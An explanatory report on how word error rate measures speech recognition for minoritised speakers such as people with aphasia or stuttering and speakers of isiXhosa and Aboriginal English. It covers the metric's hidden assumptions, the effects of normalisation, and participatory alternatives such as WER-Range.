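# Evaluating speech recognition for minoritised speakers: what word error rate misses and what can be measured instead

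## What word error rate counts and why it became the standard

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. It captions videos, takes dictation, and supplies text to voice assistants and programs that write up medical appointments. Some people who have difficulty typing rely on it to use a computer. Developers, researchers and buyers usually judge an ASR system by its word error rate (WER), roughly the percentage of words it gets wrong compared with a careful human transcript.

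Word error rate is a poor guide to how well speech recognition works for some of its users. Minoritised speakers are people whose way of speaking has low status or little institutional support where they live, however many of them there are. Examples include speakers of African American English and speakers of a language that schools and courts ignore. People who stutter, or who have aphasia (a language impairment, often after a stroke) or dysarthria (weak or poorly controlled speech muscles), are in a similar position. Recognisers tend to do worse for all these groups, and word error rate does not show which mistakes matter.

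A typical recogniser first slices the sound into short overlapping pieces, one every ten milliseconds, and turns each piece into a list of numbers that describe its energy at different pitches. One neural network, the encoder, converts these lists into a compact representation of the speech. A second network, the decoder, outputs text a few characters at a time, and each new piece of text depends on both the encoded sound and the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this design in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. They note that a system trained only on adults speaking a standard dialect can have real trouble with children or with regional and ethnic dialects, which is the weakness most relevant to this report.

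### Aligning and counting

To score a speech recogniser, a person first listens to the recording and writes down the words, which gives the reference transcript. The recogniser's output is the system transcript, which technical papers call the hypothesis. The scoring program aligns the two texts before comparing them, because otherwise, after a single missed word, every later word would sit one place too early and count as wrong. It aligns them by finding the smallest set of edits that turns the reference into the system transcript. The edits can be substitutions (one word in place of another), deletions (a reference word goes missing) or insertions (an extra word appears).

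The search works on a grid. The cell in row i and column j holds the lowest cost of matching the first i reference words with the first j system words. That cost comes from one of three neighbours: the cell above plus a deletion, the cell to the left plus an insertion, or the cell diagonally before it plus a substitution (plus nothing, if the two words are the same). The last cell holds the cheapest total, and the path back from it gives the list of errors. In sclite, the free scoring program from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a deletion or an insertion costs 3 by default and a substitution costs 4. Those weights only steer the alignment. In the final score every error counts as one:

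WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

Suppose a patient says "i do not take the blue tablets", which is seven words, and three recognisers produce three different transcripts.

| System transcript | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| i do take the blue tablets | "not" deleted | 1/7 = 14.3% | reversed |
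| i do not take them blue tablets | "them" for "the" | 1/7 = 14.3% | kept |
| i don't take blue tablets | "don't" for "do"; "not" and "the" deleted | 3/7 = 42.9% | kept |

A pharmacist who reads the first transcript will believe that the patient takes the tablets. The second and third transcripts are harmless, but the second has the same word error rate as the first, and the third has a rate three times as high.

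Insertions can push the score past 100% because N counts only the reference words. If the speaker says "yes" and the system transcribes "yes i guess so", there are three insertions and one reference word, which gives a score of 300%. A blank transcript scores exactly 100%, so a recogniser can score worse than one that outputs nothing.

The error count is also less exact when a recogniser is doing badly. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports a simulation by Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, in which the system got only about one word in five right in eight-word sentences. The true insertion rate was 100% and the true deletion rate 26.9%, but the alignment program measured 73.2% and 0.16% because it paired unrelated words and counted them as substitutions. The bias almost vanished for a good recogniser. Few modern systems fail that badly on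 clear standard speech, but this method will tend to understate the error rate for the speakers they fail most.

### Normalisation, characters and averages

Before scoring, most evaluators normalise both transcripts so that trivial differences do not count as errors. Jurafsky and Martin list the usual English rules: remove bracketed notes, remove or standardise fillers such as "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write numbers in one format, and unify British and American spelling. Applying just the contraction rule to the table above turns "i don't take blue tablets" into "i do not take blue tablets", which leaves a single deletion and a WER of 14.3%. All three transcripts then have the same WER, although one of them is dangerous.

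The cleaning rules can themselves distort the score. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, examined the cleaning code that OpenAI released with its Whisper recogniser and that many other evaluators have since adopted. When a reference spells out "Thousand, million, two, thousand, two" and the system gives the same numbers in digits, the code fuses the reference into the single number 3002 and gives a perfect transcript a word error rate of 500%. Such cases are rare, but systems often differ in how they write numbers, and Kacprzak and Fraś show that these differences can reverse a ranking. They ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, once normally and once with a prompt that made it spell numbers out. Against a reference with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate (8.38% against 8.46%). Once they normalised numbers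 on both sides, its error rate was clearly higher (8.36% against 7.87%). On Polish parliamentary speech, which is full of dates and sums, the same step lowered Whisper's error rate by two percentage points.

Outside English, the shared code does little more than lower-case the text and strip punctuation. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored the same set of nearly 700,000 system transcripts, in 52 languages, with three different tools. The average WER was 43.4% with a common library, 39.6% with Whisper's normaliser and 35.7% with their own, which also does not count split or joined compound words as errors. For one language, the gap between the last two was almost 25 percentage points. A reader who compares WERs from two papers without checking the normalisation may therefore be seeing differences in text cleaning rather than in recognition. The lowest figure is not necessarily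 the most accurate, since Kuhn and Zimmermann's method treats "setup" and "set up" as the same word.

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters instead of words. Researchers use it for Chinese, where writing does not mark word boundaries, and it penalises small spelling differences less. In the tablets example, the reference has 30 characters, counting spaces. "Them" for "the" is one character error (3.3%) and the missing "not" is four (13.3%), so CER scores the dangerous error worse than the harmless one. But it scores "i don't take blue tablets", which is also harmless, worse than either, at 20%. Still, CER seems to be closer to human judgement than WER. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on pairs of French system transcripts from which people had picked the better one. Where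 all the judges agreed, WER matched their choice 63% of the time and CER 77%. Some of WER's misses may be ties, which are frequent when a metric counts only whole words. Metrics that compare meaning did better than both.

Word error rate also depends on how errors are averaged across recordings. If a two-word clip and a 98-word clip each contain two errors, pooling all the words gives 4 errors in 100, or 4%, while scoring each clip first and averaging the scores (100% and 2%) gives 51%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the share of all words that went wrong, and the second is closer to how badly the system did on a typical recording. People who speak in short turns, such as a person with aphasia who talks in two-word phrases, contribute almost nothing to a pooled score, however badly the system does on their speech, so readers need to know which averaging method a report used.

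### The case for the metric

WER became the standard partly because of an argument about scoring software. In March 1987, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its first benchmark test for speech recognition, the competing laboratories had no agreed way to count errors. According to Pallett, who organised the tests at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), Carnegie Mellon's system could output "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and the company BBN's system wrote San Diego as two words where the reference had one. The Bureau combined the best parts of several laboratories' programs into one and fixed a single written form for each of 991 vocabulary entries.

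The rules for June 1988 also covered harmless errors. "Max" for "maximum" was arguably acceptable, and Pallett quotes a colleague who observed that most deletions of "the" leave the meaning intact. The software could flag both, but the rules still counted them as errors in the official score and allowed the more lenient analysis only as a supplement. So the people who set up the standard knew that some errors matter less than others, but they preferred a count that nobody could dispute.

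Laboratories met roughly once a year to compare scores. Jurafsky and Martin credit these contests with spreading good techniques quickly, since everyone could see which ideas had reduced errors the year before. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account of the NIST programme, reports that the lowest WER on broadcast news fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. Using the same measure throughout made it possible to track this progress.

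The same advantages hold today. Once a reference transcript exists, scoring takes very little time or money, even for hundreds of thousands of clips. Anyone who runs the same script on the same files gets the same score, and engineers can break that score down by type of error. Scoring also requires no knowledge of the language, an advantage that critics usually underrate. Many proposed replacements depend on a trained language model, and Kuhn and Zimmermann warn that such models can carry the biases of their training data and are hard to adopt for languages with few resources. For a small language with a few hours of transcribed recordings, WER or CER may be the only automatic score available.

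WER is language-independent only in its arithmetic, because languages divide text into words differently. Kacprzak and Fraś count the year 1984, written out, as one word in German, three in English and six in French. A WER of 10% therefore doesn't represent the same performance in every language. The metric works best for the purpose it was built for, which is comparing two versions of a system on the same recordings with the same normalisation.

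Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers broadly accept that content words should count for more than words like "of", but have not found a replacement for word error rate that suits every use of ASR.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The most visible use of WER today is a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. As of 27 March 2026, the ranking covered 12 datasets and 86 models from 26 organisations, according to an updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). It has separate tracks for short English clips, long English recordings and five other European languages. The scoring scripts are public, and the maintainers rerun each submission. Their code removes punctuation, capitals and filler words, converts numbers and standardises spelling. It then computes WER on each dataset and ranks models by the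 plain average, so a five-hour test set counts as much as a hundred-hour one.

On that date the top three models for short English clips scored 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. The first two differ by one error in every two thousand words. In the position paper *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) ask whether people can reliably tell a system with a 5% WER from one with 10%. They also object that an average over unrelated test sets may not describe any real use of the software.

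The short-clip average certainly describes some speakers better than others. It covers audiobooks, podcasts, business meetings, earnings calls, TED talks and the European Parliament. Two of its test sets come from LibriSpeech, a collection of volunteer audiobook readings divided into "clean" and "other" halves. According to Jurafsky and Martin, its creators ran a recogniser over all the recordings and put the speakers with lower WER in "clean", where accents are also closer to US English. The 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers in the CORAAL collection count only towards the long-recording track.

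The maintainers of the Open ASR Leaderboard acknowledge in their paper that no one model suits every purpose. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (May 2026) announced private English test sets with Australian, Canadian, Indian, British and American accents, but the default ranking still uses only the public sets. Visitors can see one average for American accents and one for non-American accents. The maintainers do not publish scores for single accents because they do not want developers to tune models to one, so a speaker of Indian English cannot use the leaderboard to check how well a model recognises Indian English.

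### What the metric takes for granted

In the 1988 tests, volunteers read prewritten sentences aloud. The vocabulary allowed only one spelling per word, so each sentence had one correct transcript. All twelve speakers had university degrees, and the rules required results for each speaker as well as the total. Nobody was using the systems in practice yet, so there were no users to observe.

Evaluators have since applied word error rate, with the same assumptions, to conversations, clinics and dialects. Some of these assumptions come more from habit than from limits of the software. For example, sclite accepts alternative reference transcripts and can weight words differently if evaluators supply the transcripts and weights. Five assumptions matter most, and each tends to fail first for minoritised speakers.

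1. There is one correct transcript. People who stutter have asked for a say in whether a transcript keeps their repetitions, while people with aphasia in another study preferred the cleanest version, as Teleki and colleagues recount, so no single reference can serve both.
2. Every word has one correct spelling. Many minoritised languages and dialects have no single accepted spelling, and a recogniser can lose marks there for writing a word exactly as some of its speakers do.
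3. Every error costs the same. Recognisers invent text more often for people with aphasia and people who stutter, some of it violent or degrading, and each invented word counts exactly as much as a dropped "the".
4. An average represents everyone. Minoritised speakers are few or absent in the usual test sets, so a system can fail them badly and its average will hardly move.
5. Nobody needs to observe the user. Errors by voice assistants affected Black and white users differently in an experiment that Teleki and colleagues cite, and a score computed from two text files cannot register that.

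## Deciding with speakers what counts as a good transcript

Counting errors requires first deciding what a correct transcript looks like. The 1988 tests used prepared sentences, so the correct transcript was known in advance. Unscripted speech leaves much more open, and in practice whoever writes the cleaning code decides, and other people then reuse those decisions. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the cleaning rules that OpenAI released with Whisper back to a single earlier academic study.

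One speaker in their recordings, who has aphasia, said "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". A transcriber could write down all 13 items, including the false start and the "um", or reduce them to the eight words "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and either version could be what somebody wanted. If the reference keeps everything and a recogniser produces the short version, it makes five deletions in 13 words, a WER of 38%. If the short version is the reference and a recogniser writes down every sound, it makes five insertions against eight words, a WER of 63%.

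### How much speakers can change

Evaluators can give speakers different amounts of influence over what counts as a good transcript. Speakers have the least influence when evaluators only ask which kind of transcript they prefer. Designing the test with speakers takes more commitment, and lets them help choose the recordings, write the transcription rules and decide which errors are serious. Speakers have the most power when they set the result a system must reach before anyone uses it, because they can then reject the system.

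In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in cities, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens, on a ladder of eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the fourth rung, and Arnstein counted it as tokenism where nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. She placed advisory committees one rung higher, at "placation", if someone else can overrule them.

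Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, cite Arnstein when they warn that projects which aspire to participation often leave communities without power to decide anything. They also use the term participation-washing for involving people so that a project looks fair while the same people as before make the decisions. A quick way to recognise it is to ask what in the test would have changed if the speakers had answered differently.

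### An audit scored the way speakers wanted

Mei and Choi's team wanted to know how well commercial speech recognition works for people with aphasia. Aphasia often makes writing and typing difficult too, so people who have it may rely on speech recognition and have few alternatives when it fails.

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a public archive of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. After filtering, the team had 4,342 clips from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 clips from 216 speakers without it. In the first two weeks of October 2023, they ran the clips through six services, from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (Whisper) and Rev AI. The speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words in a 39-second clip, compared with 100 words in 71 seconds for the others, so their clips contained a lot of silence. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing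 during long pauses, and the team had to switch to another one. That is reasonable for comparing recognisers, but a person with aphasia who used the default would probably have got worse results than the audit suggests.

To find out what people with aphasia wanted, the researchers trained in a method for conversing with them, then recruited seven members of a support group at Boston University. Five used speech recognition often or frequently. Five said it worked moderately well, one said very well and one said not well at all, which was better than the researchers had expected. Six of them then compared five versions of a sentence like the one about having a ball, from fully verbatim to heavily condensed. All six chose the most condensed version, which left out fillers, fragments, and repeated words and phrases. They agreed that it came closest to what a speaker had intended to say.

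Mei and colleagues turned these preferences into a scoring rule by removing the same things from the reference and the system transcripts before counting errors. Scored this way, every service did worse for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest error rates (12% for speakers with aphasia, 6% for the others) and Microsoft the highest (17% and 9%). The gap remained when the team compared 1,224 clips from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and length.

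They also rescored everything with the other four versions. The average error rates for speakers with aphasia all fell within two percentage points of one another, so following the speakers' preference made little difference to the services' scores. It could still change their ranking. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon with minimal cleaning, but significantly worse with the most thorough cleaning. This is surprising, because Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments by default while Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words, so Amazon might have been expected to do better against the rawer text. A shift of two points can only reorder services that are already close, so the choice of cleaning would matter little to someone comparing Rev AI with Microsoft, but it would have decided the result for a clinic choosing between Whisper and Amazon.

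The average for all speakers with aphasia also hid large differences between types of aphasia. Speakers without aphasia had an error rate of about 7%.

| Type of aphasia | Typical speech | Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with sound errors and trouble repeating | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with many wrong words | 19 | 17.8% |
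| Broca's | Short phrases, spoken with effort | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech | 12 | 30.5% |

Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, although the data included only 12 people with global aphasia. These figures are pooled. Averaging clip by clip raised the error rates by 4 to 9 points, but the gap between speakers with and without aphasia stayed similar.

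Whisper was also the only service in which the team found invented text. They checked a subset of its transcripts by hand and confirmed 56 hallucinations, 53 of them in clips of speakers with aphasia. That is about 1.2% of all clips of speakers with aphasia and 0.2% of the rest, but the true rates could be higher because nobody checked every file. Silence seems to be part of the cause, since clips with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain invented text even after the team controlled for aphasia. When they made small edits to some of the recordings, such as adding seconds of silence, they counted 85 hallucinations for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group. All the participants were worried when the researchers showed them examples from earlier work on Whisper. Some had good reason to worry, because doctors use tools built on Whisper to write up appointments.

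Six people are too few to show how widely people with aphasia share this preference. If only 60% of people with aphasia preferred the most condensed text, six chosen at random would still all pick it about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). These six were not a random sample. They belonged to one support group in one American city, and all seven survey respondents already used speech recognition. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, note that aphasia affects only about 0.06% of the population, and say that a larger interview study is under way. The results for the services are also dated. Google has replaced the model that the team tested, and after three years the ranking and the finding that only Whisper invented text are not reliable guides to today's products. The reversal between Whisper and Amazon is less dated because it is a finding about scoring rules.

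The speakers had some influence on the audit, but it was limited. If all six had chosen the verbatim version, every headline number would have been calculated against a different reference transcript. But they chose from options the researchers had written, and the researchers also picked the recordings, services and measures. Nobody asked the speakers what error rate, or how many invented sentences, would make a service unacceptable.

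### Different readers of the same recording

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on this question, surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, the clinicians who assess and treat them. The adults who stutter generally found an intended transcript, which leaves out repetitions and fillers, more useful than a verbatim one. Most of the clinicians rated the verbatim transcript highly and the intended one neutrally, because they need the disfluencies to judge severity, plan therapy and document progress.

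Both groups can be right about the same recording, since a therapist counting repetitions uses the text differently from someone sending a message to a manager. Some members of the Boston group of people with aphasia were still in therapy and were interested in less cleaned transcripts as a record of their progress. The group wanted users to be able to choose.

One practical answer is to transcribe verbatim first. Software can remove fillers and repetitions from a verbatim transcript, as Mei and colleagues did with AphasiaBank's, but restoring them to a clean one means listening to the recording again. Toyin and colleagues recommend that datasets supply both versions where feasible, and that researchers state which one their system is meant to produce. Collections of real stuttered speech often come with only one reference transcript, usually of what the speaker intended to say. In about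 7% of the papers that dealt mainly with recognising stuttered speech, the reviewers could not work out which kind of transcript the system was meant to produce.

The survey's average preference for clean text is compatible with the wish for a say over repetitions that Teleki and colleagues report among people who stutter. A person who regards stuttering as simply the way they talk may want it left in, at least sometimes, and may object to software that removes it without asking. People with aphasia in Boston, by contrast, agreed on the cleanest text because they thought it expressed what they meant. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one group's preference holds for another just because both have disfluent speech. Where a community is split, they can score a system separately in each mode it offers, or report a range of word error rates across the acceptable references.

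The survey answers can also help evaluators choose test recordings. Most respondents who stutter said that their stuttering becomes much more severe in formal or stressful situations and with certain people, so a test set of relaxed conversation would miss situations such as job interviews and calls to the bank. About 42% of respondents who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools at all, and many of those who did use them complained that assistants stop listening in the middle of a block (a moment when the speaker cannot get a sound out). An evaluator who recruits only current users will miss people who have given up on these tools. This might partly explain why most of the Boston group, who were all users, thought speech recognition worked moderately well.

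The stuttering survey also has weaknesses. Two clinicians drafted the questions, which went out through clinicians' professional networks and local communities. Most respondents who stutter were between 18 and 44 and rated their stuttering as mild to moderate. A self-help group that rejects the idea of treating stuttering might have asked different questions and given different answers.

### Five opinions on how to write isiXhosa

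Speakers can also disagree even when they all want the transcript for the same purpose. The clearest example comes from Langa, a Cape Town township of about 50,000 people, most of whom speak isiXhosa as their main language.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems for Low-Resource Language Speakers*, Reitmaier, Wallington and colleagues (2022) originally planned either a voice reminder tool or a way to search for music and videos by voice. They invited twelve residents of Langa and a nearby township to try out both ideas. Eleven of the twelve preferred to record their reminders in English, and one young man said that a reminder in isiXhosa would be "kind of embarrassing" at his age. When asked to practise spoken reminders on WhatsApp, most pairs sent a few and then chatted by voice message instead. All the participants sent voice messages every day, but they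 found it hard to keep up with large groups or find old messages. By the end of the day, the local facilitator summed up the group's view as "Voice Messaging is the way to go".

The researchers dropped their plans and worked on transcribing voice messages instead. Although this was formally only a consultation, it changed the purpose of the system and therefore the test. Commands like "remind me to bring an umbrella" are short and predictable. The messages people sent switched between English and isiXhosa within a sentence and were harder to transcribe. They became part of the test data.

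Later, residents used an app to transcribe recordings of people talking about the COVID-19 pandemic, and their transcripts of the same speech differed widely. Markl, Wallington and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic transcription and (de)standardisation*, showed five participants several of these versions and asked which was best and why. The five disagreed on most examples.

Some of the disagreement was about slang, such as one speaker's shortening of "kengoku" to "kengok". A participant wanted the short form because it was what the speaker had said, while others called it incorrect because a letter was missing. Word boundaries were also a problem. IsiXhosa builds long words by stringing small units together, and one participant thought the same sounds should be written as one word when someone speaks fast and separately when they speak slowly. English words caused the most trouble. For "quarantine",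 one participant thought the English spelling made more sense, another insisted that only the isiXhosa spelling was correct, and a third accepted both but would use the English one.

Speakers have reasons for departing from standard isiXhosa. Missionaries produced the first isiXhosa dictionaries and grammars, and European linguists and publishers later pushed through spelling reforms that African writers resisted. Many speakers in Cape Town feel alienated from the standard taught in schools. Markl and colleagues argue that a recogniser that transcribed private voice messages in that standard would bring it into a part of life where people may not want it. Scoring transcripts against the standard would favour such a recogniser.

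Five people are too few to show what Langa as a whole prefers, but they are enough to refute the assumption that there is one correct transcript, since a single honest disagreement would do that. Small samples can show what people care about and where they differ, but they give poor estimates of how many hold each view. Markl and colleagues suggest online surveys and transcription apps for reaching more people. Until someone does that, an evaluator would do better to accept several spellings of a word than to let five people vote on one.

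### Aboriginal English and yarning

Asking speakers what they want from a transcript works only if they feel free to disagree with the person asking. In Australia, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people often don't. Around 80% of them speak Aboriginal English, a variety with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary that many mainstream speakers wrongly regard as bad English. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, Indigenous people tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive, and may say yes to a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. A questionnaire about transcript styles could therefore get unanimous answers that don't reflect what speakers prefer.

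Glenys Collard, a Nyungar scholar, and Celeste Rodríguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, have instead used yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling. An Aboriginal fieldworker leads a group conversation with no predetermined questions. "They're all in their own space, feeling safe," Collard says in the University of Western Australia's *It's all in the yarning*.

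In February 2025 Google and the university announced a joint project to build a dataset of Aboriginal English and use it to improve speech recognition. Unstructured yarning best captures how people really talk, but Collard and Rodríguez Louro ruled it out for a test set that others would share. In their earlier work, people who felt safe had told stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide. The university keeps those recordings closed, and the two researchers did not want such material to reach a technology company. An Aboriginal-owned company designed picture prompts on everyday topics such as fishing or going to the shops, and Indigenous research assistants are to check the recordings and delete anything culturally unsafe. The recordings will probably be somewhat tamer than everyday speech, so scores on them may slightly overstate how well a recogniser works.

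Aboriginal people have shaped this project more than speakers shaped the aphasia audit. The researchers approached Aboriginal scholars about an advisory committee before securing funding. An Indigenous team collected over 100 hours of YouTube videos in Aboriginal English, and the project used the videos to draft transcription rules with community members. Under these rules, transcribers keep words from ancestral languages, add a translation, and write down sentence endings such as "unna" and "inni". The rules will change as new cases turn up.

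Hutchinson and colleagues planned to interview Aboriginal community members about how much it matters that a transcript matches the reference, compared with other considerations. Evaluators rarely ask this, because most assume that a closer match is better. They also planned to add commonly accepted spellings to the WER calculation, so that "Blak", a spelling some Indigenous people choose deliberately, would not count as an error for "Black".

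The interview results published so far concern voice-operated products and include no findings on transcript fidelity. In *'We gotta act white'*, Rodriguez Louro (2025) reports on Indigenous-led interviews in which people described putting on a "professional white voice" to get a phone to call a relative, even in their own kitchens. They wanted the technology to recognise words such as "dardy" (cool, from the Nyungar language) and to cope with Aboriginal accents, but cautioned that Aboriginal people do not all sound the same. Some blamed themselves when a device failed, and one wondered whether it was "because I have a low IQ". Asking speakers how well a system works may therefore miss some failures, since people who blame themselves may not report them as failures of the system.

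*A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025) reports that the university owns the dataset, collects the recordings and interviews community members, while Google pays, evaluates the models and improves them. Google also chose the goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues concede that this kept Indigenous people from having full control. On Arnstein's ladder, an advisory committee alone would count as placation. This project ranks higher because Collard co-authored the research and leads the team that can delete recordings. Nobody has said publicly who will decide whether the improved recogniser is good enough.

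Timing may matter as much as formal power. According to SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English*, Aboriginal English was due to arrive in Google's services in mid-2026, though cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay it. The interviews on fidelity can change the test only if their results come before the launch.

### Participation that changes nothing

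Projects like these are rare. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech, published between 2010 and October 2025, and fewer than one in five reported working with people who stutter or with clinicians. These people helped to collect or label data in 24 papers, but took part in evaluation in only seven, about 3% of the total.

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers on fairness in speech and language technology. None of the 31 papers from machine learning and language processing used a definition of fairness worked out with speakers or described a community-led audit. Most defined fairness mathematically, for example as equal error rates for different groups. Eleven other papers came from human-computer interaction, a field that often interviews users and designs with them,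 but the review found that this work rarely reached the people who build and score the models. The review is small, and some of the papers deal with written text such as tweets, so it is better evidence of a gap in the research than of what companies do.

The Australian interviews suggest that equal error rates alone might not satisfy speakers. A recogniser could reach equal error rates on recordings in which everyone had switched to their "professional white voice", and the interviewees would still have to change how they speak at home. If they helped to define fairness, they would probably require the test to use the way they talk to their families.

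Transcription rules can be called "co-designed" even if speakers had no say in them. *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (2026), which describes a dataset of impaired speech in Akan, a language of Ghana, reports that the team co-designed its transcription rules with linguistic experts to make transcribers more consistent. Experts can help with that, but linguistic training doesn't tell them whether speakers want their repetitions included in the text.

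One reasonable objection to asking speakers to do more is that participation takes time, and they are often the people with the least to spare. Hutchinson and colleagues were wary of forcing control onto community partners who are already overburdened. The workshop participants in Langa were paid, but respondents to the stuttering survey were not. Participation need not make scoring slow or expensive. In the aphasia audit, six people answered a question once, and a script then applied their answer to thousands of clips, as it could to any later version of the same services. Most of the work is done at the start, although someone should repeat the question from time to time because preferences and products change.

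Toyin and colleagues propose an easy way to discourage token participation, which is for authors to report who took part and at which stages as routinely as they report the size of a dataset. It would help to add what the researchers changed as a result of that participation.

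## Choosing the reference transcript

People who stutter, their therapists and people with aphasia can want different transcripts of the same recording, so an evaluator has to choose one before scoring. The rules a transcriber follows are called a transcription convention, and research on scoring mostly compares three conventions.

Clinicians rely on verbatim transcripts, which include disfluencies, to find the words that trigger a stutter and to tell types of aphasia apart. Intended transcripts, which record what the speaker meant to say, suit dictation and voice commands. Someone who says "c- call call my sister" wants the phone to call their sister, and would not want the repetition in a dictated text message.

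A legal transcript keeps hedges, because "I think" and "I know" are different evidence, but corrects slips that don't affect the meaning, so "I was go- going" becomes "I was going". Some lawyers may not accept these corrections. *SpeechSpectrum* (2026) describes court stenographers as needing every hesitation and false start. It proposes letting users choose how much detail a transcript keeps, and in its study of 52 people, control over the transcript's form helped them with their tasks.

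### Three transcripts of the same recordings

Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, measured how much the choice of reference transcript matters. They used just under nine hours of interviews with 59 people from AphasiaBank, the archive behind the aphasia audit. Of these people, 29 had no aphasia, 18 had fluent aphasia and 12 had a non-fluent type such as Broca's. Trained transcribers at Rev, a transcription company, wrote a verbatim, an intended and a legal transcript of every recording. Rev calls its intended style "non-verbatim", and transcribers using it also tidy the speaker's grammar.

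Choi and colleagues then scored seven set-ups against all three references. Five were versions of Rev's recogniser, which lets the customer choose an output style. The other two were Whisper and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper trained to keep disfluencies. The table gives the WER for five of the seven.

| System and output style | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Intended reference |
|---|---|---|---|
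| Rev v2, verbatim | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Rev v2, intended | 16.18% | 11.46% | 9.04% |
| Rev v3, legal | 16.00% | 10.96% | 14.76% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.85% | 20.48% | 19.19% |
| CrisperWhisper | 29.67% | 26.20% | 30.65% |

The first row is one set of system transcripts, scored three times. Insertions made up 2.18 points of the error rate against the verbatim reference and 12.26 points against the intended reference, because every "um" that the recogniser had correctly transcribed then counted as an extra word. The ranking of the two Rev v2 styles also depends on the reference, and each style did best against the reference that matched it.

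The comparison between Rev and the other systems is much less reliable. Rev's transcribers wrote the references, so they follow Rev's house style, and Choi did part of the work as an intern at Rev. CrisperWhisper also did worse than ordinary Whisper against verbatim references, which is odd because its developers trained it to transcribe verbatim.

### WER-Range and Epistemic Injustice Distance

Choi and colleagues propose that evaluators report a WER-Range, the lowest and highest WER across all the accepted conventions. For Rev v2 in verbatim style, the range is 9.81% to 17.38%. A fuller version, which lists every score with the name of its convention, seems better because a reader who needs a verbatim transcript can't tell from the range alone which end applies. Choi and colleagues reject averaging because a system that scores between 10% and 14% can have the same average as one that scores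 between 5% and 19%. A narrow range can also reflect consistently poor performance. CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range of the seven systems because it did badly under every convention.

For Rev v2 in verbatim style, the range is much wider for speakers with aphasia.

| Speakers | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Intended reference | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without aphasia | 4.03% | 5.71% | 8.76% | 4.73 points |
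| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 13.92% | 26.06% | 12.14 points |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 19.60% | 30.44% | 12.91 points |

They turn this into a measure called Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID), which is the extra error a group receives because a benchmark insists on one reference:

EID = the average, over a group's utterances, of (WER against the enforced reference − lowest WER against any accepted reference)

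Choi and colleagues treat the intended transcript as the enforced reference because widely used test sets such as LibriSpeech contain clean text. EID is then 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points for speakers with non-fluent aphasia and 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points for speakers without aphasia. They interpret the 8.18-point difference as a burden that the choice of reference puts on people with non-fluent aphasia.

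The formula uses the best reference for each utterance, but the worked figures use one best reference for the whole group. Suppose a group has two utterances. One scores 30% against the intended reference and 10% against the verbatim one, and the other scores 10% and 20%. The group averages are 20% and 15%, so the group calculation gives 20 − 15 = 5 points. The lower score for each utterance is 10%, so the formula gives 20 − 10 = 10 points. An average of lowest scores can never exceed the lowest average, so any error in the published EIDs makes them too small. Correcting them could widen or narrow the 8.18-point difference between the groups, because both groups' figures would rise by unknown amounts.

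A bigger problem is that a system can have an EID of zero and still perform very unequally across groups. Rev v3 in intended style has an EID of zero for every group, because the enforced reference is also the one that suits it best. Yet its WER is 7.77% for speakers without aphasia and 21.61% for those with non-fluent aphasia, a gap of almost 14 percentage points. Choi and colleagues say that a matching convention serves all groups equally well, which these error rates contradict. They acknowledge that a recogniser that outputs nothing also has an EID of zero, since a blank transcript is 100% wrong against every reference.

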